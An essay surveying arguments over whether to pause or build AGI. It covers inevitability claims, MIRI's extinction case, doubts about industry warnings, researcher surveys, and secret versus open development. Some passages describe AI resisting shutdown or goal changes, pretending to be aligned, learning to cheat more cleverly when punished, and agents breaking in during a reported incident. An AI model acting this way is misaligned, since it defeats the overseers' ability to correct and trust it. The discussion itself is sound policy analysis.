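In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argues that waiting until people are much more confident about safety is a rational option that hardly anyone discusses. In May 2025 he considered a pause on all frontier AI unfeasible and not quite warranted yet, but he wanted countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger one. Meanwhile, he would have developers follow a proposal from Anthony Aguirre and build AI with at most two of three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Such tools could still help to cure diseases. He also discusses a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, to concentrate on technologies that help humanity defend itself. Sharpe illustrates Buterin's proposal with a picture of the paths open to humanity, three of which are bad. He leaves the problem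 of keeping a critical mass of people from choosing a bad path "as an exercise for the reader", but builders say nobody can solve it.

The researcher Carl Shulman replied beneath Sharpe's essay that a badly designed pause could make matters worse. He agrees that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies. But he argues that if the United States slowed down without an agreement, China would narrow the gap, and both countries would then have less time to spare for safety when AI became most dangerous. He therefore thinks campaigners should ask for an international agreement rather than for America to pause first.

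Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways this could turn out differently. The country that kept going might gain a large enough lead to be careful. It might feel less pressure and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two were less likely than a tighter race. He agreed that the third was partly true but still expected the gap to close. Nobody in the exchange had data on how a rival would respond. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, objected to asking only for what seems realistic, arguing that campaigners who call a moratorium unrealistic help to make it so.

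Matthew Barnett, also replying to Sharpe, denied that the companies face a coordination problem. He argued that a factory can dump its waste on other people, but AI developers would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else, and the benefits of AI would be widely shared. He thinks the companies go fast because they judge the risk worth taking. This seems only half right, because an engineer who accepts a 10% chance of death for a fortune may be weighing his own life sensibly, but he is also risking the lives of eight billion people who would not receive the fortune. If Barnett is right about the companies' motives, however, they are building AI because they want to, and the inevitability argument explains less of their behavior.

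### A careful builder may be no safer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accept that one company's withdrawal would not save anyone. But in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who made it. They write in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* that an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

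MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one. It also argues that to complete long and difficult tasks, an AI has to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles, including people who try to switch it off or change its goal. In its view, developers cannot reliably choose that goal, because they train the AI's behaviour and do not see what produces it. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat that junk food now exploits. Engineers normally fix such problems by trial and error, but with a superintelligence they may not survive the first serious error.

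MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at 90% or more unless governments respond aggressively. At such odds, it hardly matters whether a developer is careful or careless. If a careless developer has a 95% chance of causing catastrophe and a careful one has a 94% chance, even a careful developer certain to replace the careless one would lower the risk by only one percentage point. If it also sped up the race slightly, the added harm would outweigh that benefit.

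The conclusion depends on the odds being that bad. A review in Lawfare finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. The founders of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, also reply to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to answer, so they respond to the book as the work of the community's central figure.

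The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence for each side. MIRI would expect such a break-in from agents that pursue a goal around obstacles, but the same agents followed their rule against manipulating people. MIRI can answer that this partial success with weaker models proves little, since many of the worst problems appear only later. But if alignment is hard but not nearly hopeless with present methods, a developer's care could make a large difference.

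### Believing it may help to make it true

Many critics argue that the prediction that advanced AI is inevitable is self-fulfilling. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the prediction to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to create superintelligence. Anyone who believes superintelligence is coming has a strong reason to build it first, and each new competitor gives the others more reason to hurry. If human-level AI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

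OpenAI's history fits this account. Altman thought in 2015 that AI was coming and that someone other than Google should build it first, so he helped found what became Google's strongest competitor. Borretti thinks the belief that superintelligence is inevitable also leads people who work on safety to look for ways to make it go well, without ever seriously considering preventing it.

However, the belief that AI is inevitable can help bring AI about and still be correct. Once several well-funded companies hold this belief, a company that gives it up will still have real rivals. Profit also gives companies a reason to build AI whether or not they think it is inevitable, and neither Fisher and Severini nor Borretti measures how much of the race is due to belief and how much to profit. The criticism that the belief is self-fulfilling is most useful to people who can influence all the competitors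 at once, especially legislators.

Three studies examine how people talk or reason about inevitability. They help show where the claim appears and what it leads people to ignore. They cannot show that the claim is false, because an executive's self-serving statement can still be true.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs that senators shared: that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies developing it uphold the nation's values. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Leach also found that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by describing AI as unstoppable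 but also as so fragile that strict regulation would stall it.

She attributes the senators' view to the influence of industry, but her method cannot establish this because it does not compare what senators believed before and after hearing the witnesses. Booker also spoke of the genie two hearings before Dally did. Her most telling example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. He said of a pause that some experts had requested, "I don't think it's going to happen". He was right, but he was forecasting a choice that was partly up to Congress, and he was one of the few people in the room who could have helped to make the pause happen.

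Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, closely compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds that both men present AI as the next stage of human history and leave out the companies, investors and decisions that produce it. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to "the Intelligence Age", and sums up years of disputed research and enormous spending in the words "deep learning worked". The evidence from Amodei's essay is weaker, because the passage Barkett quotes about where humanity "was already headed" concerns democracy and the rule of law, which AI only helps people reach sooner. Barkett acknowledges that two essays cannot show how readers respond, and he does not argue that either man is wrong about AI.

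Fisher and Severini come closest to testing the prediction. They reviewed decades of writing by people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it, and found that the two camps disagree mostly about history rather than technology. Anyone certain that transformative AI is coming must also be certain that machines can be intelligent, that trends from the distant past will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. Sceptics make doubtful extrapolations too. Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, but US adoption has passed 90%.

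The paper dates from January 2025, and some of the doubts it reports are now less convincing. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that models trained on human examples would not do better than humans, but AI now contributes new results in mathematics. This makes it harder to doubt that powerful AI could arrive soon, but it doesn't affect whether governments could prevent that.

### What the critics want

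Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence, and Soares told The Spectator that states should back it with military force. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls only for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. This would leave today's AI alone and could eventually allow superintelligence, but the statement does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been met. One reader of a repost objected that a law would only move the work out of public view. Lovely's point about computing power partly answers this, since a project that needs so many chips is difficult to hide.

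Such demands may have more political support than talk of inevitability suggests. Lovely reports that in the few polls that asked Americans whether they wanted superhuman AI, large majorities said no. His 2026 book *Obsolete* describes alliances that cross party lines. One, according to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), put Elon Musk and a large trade union on the same side against Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. Evitable, a nonprofit founded by the AI professor David Krueger, is trying to organise this opposition around the message that AI is "a political choice".

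Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban as well. Shulman's objection would apply to a purely national ban unless China agreed to something similar.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the plaintiffs were relying on California's laws against unfair business practices and citing the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs take those warnings at face value, which many other critics of the industry refuse to do.

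## The case for doubting the warnings

Many sceptics think warnings of extinction are good for business, and that this explains why developers issue them while continuing to build. The conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, argues that Anthropic wants the government to stop its competitors from catching up. Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, quotes the investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 American housing collapse, as calling the warnings self-serving "hype and puffery".

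Sceptics differ over what companies gain from warning about AI. The warnings could bring free advertising, fewer questions about the harm AI already does, or laws that keep smaller rivals out. Each explanation needs its own evidence, since a warning that helps a company sell shares may have no effect on legislation.

### What the companies might gain

The warnings may work as advertising. An AI system capable of killing everyone could presumably also do routine office work, so the warnings may impress customers as well as frighten them. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* calls Anthropic's message a "commercially useful" doomerism that can help hype its share offering. Investors have even more reason to be impressed, because the fear and the expected profits both depend on AI soon outdoing people at most work. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*,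 points out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while it warned of disaster.

Blake Richards, an AI researcher at McGill University, and three colleagues made the fullest case for the distraction explanation in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They argue that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so making extinction a global priority would take attention from mass surveillance, disinformation, biased systems and lost jobs. They also argue that work on extinction can get in the way of work on known harms, but not the reverse. For example, a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to run might make a rogue AI less likely but also make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies.

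They consider extinction very unlikely because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without humans only in a fully automated economy, and people could intervene at each step towards one. They compare the fear to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else however improbable it is. That comparison works only if the probability is tiny. Someone who puts it at 10% can justify worrying without assuming the harm is infinite.

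Richards and colleagues think most people raising the alarm are sincere but have not considered its side effects, and they do not allege a plot. One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, whose AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had signed the extinction statement they were criticising. This suggests that if the companies were using warnings of extinction to divert attention, they had not agreed to do so.

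The capture explanation takes its name from regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Three days after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Ahmed (2026) accused AI firms, in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Karpf objects more specifically that Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Such a law would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more.

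This advantage depends on whom the rules cover. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises the proposals Amodei published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test it, and the government could block its training as well as its release. Those rules would bind Anthropic immediately but would not affect a small firm that builds products on existing models. They would most hinder a well-funded challenger trying to reach the frontier.

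### Whether people with nothing to sell are worried

The blogger Scott Alexander considers all three explanations "clearly false". Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence about unaffiliated experts is the latest AI Impacts survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 of them after excluding people they had invited by mistake.

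The survey's 2023 round asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In 2024 they were 10% and 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

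Frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply. Grace, who has argued for slowing AI down, addresses this concern about the 2023 survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the team paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

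In a comment on that round beneath *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano asked how large the bias would have to be to matter, and suggested imagining that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. If that were true of the 2024 survey, the share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 51% to about 26%, still a large minority of the field.

The exact percentages deserve little trust because the wording of the questions affected the answers, as it had in 2022. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The survey is much better evidence that worry is common among people who have no AI company to promote. Portfolio.hu reports that it probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which now publish less. That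 weakens the survey as a forecast but makes it a better test of whether only insiders are alarmed.

The companies' publicity is unlikely to fully explain outsiders' fear, since AI Impacts has found a median of at least 5% in every survey round since 2016, before Anthropic existed. Still, these figures do not compare outsiders with company staff, so they do not establish that outsiders are "just as concerned", as Alexander claims. The researchers also disagree on a remedy. In 2024, 34% favoured faster global progress over the next five years, 34% slower and 29% the current pace, though 72% wanted more safety research.

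The same survey helps to test the distraction explanation. About 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio.hu describes another survey, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks. Even assuming practical safeguards, they gave each of five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The five included dangerous AI capabilities, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Experts can apparently worry about extinction without neglecting other risks, but none of these surveys measured whether legislators can.

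### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander traces Amodei's concern to a debate about superintelligence in October 2013, when Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to OpenAI's executives. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

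Altman also gave an early warning, writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast this quote with his 2023 testimony to Congress in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It. They write that his testimony did not mention the threat and listed worries such as privacy, children's safety and disinformation. If the industry were using talk of extinction to distract from everyday harms, he would probably have raised it before Congress.

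These histories make it hard to believe that the leaders invented the danger to sell a product, but they are weaker evidence about how the leaders use it now. Altman's fear of AI was part of his case for founding OpenAI, and his testimony suggests that he adjusts what he says to his audience. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that he talks more about risks than benefits partly because AI companies that praise their products can sound like propagandists. That may be a scruple, but a sceptic could reply that talking about risks also makes a company sound trustworthy.

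The advertising explanation also implies that companies would want their staff to spread the alarm, but the blogger Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current employees rarely speak publicly about extinction, because company culture discourages it and some lack permission. Jacob Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" when he resigned from Anthropic, and has said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

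### What investors made of it

On Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's call to slow down, investors sold AI shares. The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* reports that SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2%, and that an index of chipmakers dropped 6%. If the executives were trying to raise AI share prices that day, they did not succeed.

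The losses were smaller by the close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index weighted towards technology, fell 0.56% on a day when oil prices and an expected rise in interest rates also worried investors. A trader quoted in Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) said the fall was probably "more of a hiccup". Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, noted that the chipmaker Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. She argues that investors were separating companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

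Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so share prices couldn't directly show how the essay affected its value. International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development* mentions reports that Nvidia was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic that same day. Investors may have expected a slowdown to hurt the industry's suppliers without thinking worse of the company that proposed it. They were also reacting to a call for restraint, and a warning that AI is frighteningly powerful might well have pushed prices up if it hadn't suggested building less of it.

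Altman then said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, citing safety, while Anthropic kept to its schedule for going public. Karpf takes Anthropic's decision as a sign of its priorities, saying Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Hot Air reported on 1 December that Anthropic had listed at a value of about $1.5 trillion. If so, Amodei was still asking for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement around the time the shares began trading, though the limit could cost his new shareholders money.

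His staff had a lot at stake too. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected many people who care deeply about AI safety to become very rich when their employers went public. Even if they are not lying, the money gives them a reason to find the case for staying persuasive.

### Sincere, right, or fit to regulate

An AI company's warning can be true even if its motives are suspect, though sceptics often treat doubts about motives as doubts about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI executives are often two-faced, but also that the danger is worse than the executives admit. A Washington Post editorial, summarised in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argues that people who work closely with AI have no special knowledge of what future machines will become. That is a fair objection to treating Coxon's fear as proof, since he could be sincere and still be wrong. The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded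 an AI lab, so suspicion about motives applies to reassurance as well.

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but does not want him to design the rules. He mainly criticizes Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to each frontier company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's backers funded equal salaries, they would hardly be independent. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

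This objection holds even if every warning is true. It grows stronger with the danger, because a compromised inspector can do more harm when the technology is more dangerous. Amodei's November proposals partly meet the objection, since they would give government agencies the power to test and block models. But they leave open who would choose and pay the licensed testers, and Hot Air suspects the testers would come from Anthropic's own circle. Its evidence is a set of funding links and personal relationships, which do not show control.

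Personal sacrifices are the best evidence of sincerity, because someone who was bluffing would avoid them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he risked losing $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz left Google DeepMind after seven years and rejected offers from other AI companies. These people were evidently sincere, but their sacrifices are little evidence that the executives who stayed are sincere too.

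The executives' own sacrifices have been smaller. OpenAI can still sell its shares later, and it may have had other reasons to wait. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a close race that is a real sacrifice, though a company seeking a reputation for care might happily make it. Private documents are harder to stage, and the OpenAI founders' 2017 emails already mix fear of an AI dictatorship with hopes of financial returns.

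Congress could test Anthropic's motives with a bill that adopted Amodei's proposals, exempted every developer well behind the frontier, and assigned the testing to an agency whose staff Anthropic could neither choose nor pay. The bill would give the company the safeguards it says it wants without the protection from small rivals that its critics say it wants. The response of Anthropic's lobbyists would be better evidence of its motives than another essay.

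## The arguments for secret and for open development

Outside testers can check only what a company lets them see. People who think AI could be catastrophic disagree about how much companies should reveal. Some want careful developers to work in secret so that reckless ones cannot copy them. Others think secrecy would leave a few people to judge a danger to everyone, with nobody able to correct their mistakes.

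A developer can be open about some things and secret about others. It can publish its research, its code or a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. A developer can also disclose what its models can do, how it tries to make them safe and what it plans to do with them, without giving anyone a copy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness as a matter of degree in each of these respects. He notes that even the most open laboratory could go further by installing webcams so that outsiders could follow its meetings.

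The debate is mostly about five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Research and code | Weights | Capabilities and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified state project | Secret | Secret | Known to chosen officials and staff |
| Company that releases nothing until it has finished | Secret | Secret | Known to staff and perhaps investors |
| Research group that stops publishing | Secret unless it decides otherwise | Often none to release | Largely unknown outside the group |
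| Transparency to outsiders | Mostly secret | Guarded | Public, and independent researchers can test the models |
| Open weights | Often public, at least in part | Public | Anyone can test the released model |

The best-known frontier developers fall between full secrecy and full openness. They sell access to their leading models, keep the weights private, and describe a model's capabilities and risks when they release it. Outsiders learn much less about internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own unreleased models.

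### How openness could tighten the race

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean publishing code and ideas as soon as is practical. He asks how this would affect two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and ensuring that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

He expects openness to speed up AI development, but only modestly. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people who care mainly about those alive today might welcome advanced AI arriving even slightly sooner. But everyone would have less time to prepare for it. Safety researchers would also gain less than other AI researchers from a general move towards publishing, because they already share much of their work.

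Bostrom gives more weight to the effect on competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can stay close to the leader. He imagines a developer that has a working superintelligence but needs six more months to design, install and test a way of controlling it. This work may be impossible to do earlier because the method depends on the details of the finished system.

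Whether the developer can pause for those six months without losing its lead depends on the capability lag, which is how far behind its rivals are. If they are nine months behind, it will still be three months ahead after the pause. If it has published its methods and they are only two months behind, it will end up four months behind them. With enough rivals that close, Bostrom expects at least one to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

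A close race also penalises safety measures that make an AI less effective. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept the slower AI for a while and use the time to find a better method or persuade others not to launch the faster version, but a developer with a small lead could be overtaken.

However, openness makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published the month OpenAI was announced, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that the elites of the 1910s and 1920s had seen the atomic bomb coming. Few people would want them to prevent nuclear tyranny by giving everyone a bomb. The comparison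 fits any AI system that one careless owner could use to cause a catastrophe, but it is unfair when applied to today's AI, which has many peaceful uses.

Musk's argument also assumes that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because systems built on the same published code may share the same flaw. Even AIs that restrain one another might not protect people, just as competition among early humans did not protect the other human species living alongside them. He also worries that some future weapon will be cheap to use and very hard to defend against. The more independent groups have advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to use such a weapon, and the harder it is to get them all to agree not to.

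It is less clear whether openness would help those who are already powerful. Once everybody has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and rich companies and governments can buy it. But small teams no longer have to make every discovery themselves. Bostrom shows why this matters with a deliberately simple model. If each researcher has a given idea at a rate of r per year, the chance that a lone researcher has it within y years is

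p = 1 − e^(−ry)

and the chance that a group of n researchers has it is

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If the AI requires k such ideas, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to find any one idea, but about 290 times as likely to find all three if three are needed. The lone researcher therefore has almost no chance when everyone works in secret. If other people have published two of the three ideas, the group is only about 6.6 times as likely to succeed. Openness therefore favours existing powers if hardware is the main obstacle, and small newcomers if the obstacle is one last idea. Bostrom did not know which obstacle it would be.

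Bostrom also sees a safety benefit in openness. Developers get regular feedback on whether their AI works but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders can correct that bias, and they may care more about the public good than people whose income depends on the product. But openness could make an exceptionally conscientious group's work less safe, since it would let in less careful people. He adds in a note that most groups will consider themselves exceptionally conscientious whether or not they are.

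His advice depends on what a developer is thinking of sharing:

- **Safety methods and known risks:** share them, as long as this does not reveal too much else.
- **Goals and governance:** generally share them. Rivals who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.
- **Capabilities and forecasts:** the effects are mixed. Governments and the public can prepare better, but rivals may race harder.
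- **Research and code:** sharing does little harm while advanced AI is far off, because the knowledge would spread anyway. Near the end it could remove the leader's chance to slow down.

Bostrom himself points out that a developer who follows the last piece of advice, and so keeps the right to become secret later, cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. That promise was a main attraction of openness. His condition that advanced AI be far off was easier to accept in 2017 than in late 2026, when AI agents do much of the work at the companies developing it. By his reasoning, this weakens the case for publishing frontier methods but not the case for publishing safety methods.

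### Developers that chose secrecy

Some groups reached similar conclusions about their own work. MIRI (2018) announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Its researchers were looking for the right concepts for thinking about alignment, not training large models, and they could not tell in advance whether those concepts would also help people build more powerful AI.

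MIRI used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate the uncertainty about which ideas are safe to publish. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds. It makes results more reliable but does not speed up a computer, so publishing a similar idea would be safe. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. An insight into alignment might be of either kind, and it could take years to find out which.

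The institute also thought secrecy would help its staff think. Some had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Staff would also spend less time explaining half-formed ideas. MIRI compared such ideas to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to others than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later produced. MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems, and considered this a real drawback.

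The only evidence that secrecy improved the research is the researchers' own impressions, and outsiders could hardly check unpublished results. MIRI also thought that secrecy about basic ideas would matter less if powerful AI was close, because nobody would have time to turn those ideas into new methods. This is compatible with Bostrom's nearly opposite advice to become more secretive as powerful AI gets close, because he was worried about methods that a rival could use at once.

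Safe Superintelligence (SSI) practiced secrecy across the whole company. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and Fortune (2024) described it as a commercial enterprise dedicated to safe superintelligence. It planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the company discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to leave their phones in a box that blocks radio signals.

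Sutskever has since become less sure of the plan. When the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him in November 2025 whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He said a company with nothing to sell could stay out of the "rat race" and avoid the compromises it forces. But he had come to put more weight on releasing AI step by step. He argued that people, including most of those who work on AI, find it hard to imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they see every day, and that reading an essay about such a system is no substitute for seeing it. He predicted that AI companies would become much more "paranoid" about safety once their systems began to feel powerful, and that governments and the public would want to act too.

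Secrecy may keep a developer from provoking its rivals, but if he is right, it also delays the alarm that might persuade those rivals and the government to slow down. Bostrom's analysis largely leaves out this drawback. Sutskever added that even a company going straight to superintelligence would release it gradually. A gradual release would help people adjust, but only after the company had built the system.

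SSI has not publicly abandoned the plan. In SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), the company still says it has "one goal and one product". NVIDIA invested after getting what the announcement calls rare access to SSI's closely guarded research, and NVIDIA's chips will increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected the company's first language model within days, while Sutskever stayed silent. It also reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still gave SSI's aim in the original words.

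SSI's secrecy frees it from having to please customers but not investors. A supplier that makes money from faster AI development has seen SSI research that the public has not. SSI is more secretive than most young laboratories, but many of them have also released little. Singh cites an Economist count of 29 new AI research companies, of which fewer than 35% had a commercial product and only just over half had published any code.

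### The case for a single state project

A government could go further by merging the leading companies into one classified project. Bostrom does not propose this, but he discusses nationalisation, and his analysis provides most of the arguments for it. A project that combined several companies' researchers and chips would have fewer close rivals and perhaps a longer lead. It could then spend six months on control work, or accept a safe system that ran slowly. Its managers would not need to please customers or shareholders, and an elected government would be in charge instead of a handful of executives. A state could also guard the model weights better than a company.

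For a government takeover to work, officials have to know when to step in. Bostrom points out that openness about capabilities would help, because officials could see which project was close to a breakthrough. Openness about research and code, however, would leave the government less to take over, because it would spread the technology among many groups in many countries.

The national version of the inevitability argument would still apply to such a project, which would end the race among American companies but not the race with China. China might respond with a similar project, and the gain in safety would then depend on how far ahead the first project was. The American project would also put the most powerful technology in the world under the control of one government, which would reassure only people who trust that government and its successors.

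### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, used to think openness was bad for humanity. He expected it to produce an intense race won by someone who neglected safety or used AI to seize power. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

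He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task, and he thought there was a good chance that somebody would train one before 2030. He guessed that companies were already waiting three to nine months to announce new capabilities. He expected them to wait longer to announce AGI, while they used it to automate their research and build something more powerful. They would keep it secret because they feared a public backlash, competitors racing to catch up, and enemies who might shut them down. Secrecy would also be easier than in earlier projects, since AI would do work that once required many people.

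Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making the newest AI trustworthy and checking whether it was. A similarly small group of executives and chosen government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo gives examples of questions they might face. If the company's leaders and the government disagree, whose orders should the AI follow? If it has behaved well so far, is it only pretending? Should the company retrain it so that people can monitor its thoughts, even though that would take time, cost money and make it less capable?

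He distinguishes alignment failures that people can notice and fix from those that lead the AI to hide the problem. Once an AI is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their systems, a single hidden failure could be catastrophic. In his view, the most likely result of secret development is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. Some later evidence makes this more plausible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano describes AI models that are punished for cheating and sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A small team could easily mistake the drop in visible cheating for success.

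Government involvement would not necessarily help, because an official who seems to be supervising a secret project could end up helping to hide it. Kokotajlo argues that even a project leader who wanted to seize power would tell the White House. A President surprised by a whistleblower might shut the project down, but one who already knew about it and had helped to protect it from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. The President could not assess the safety arguments himself, and every expert he consulted would be another person who could leak the secret.

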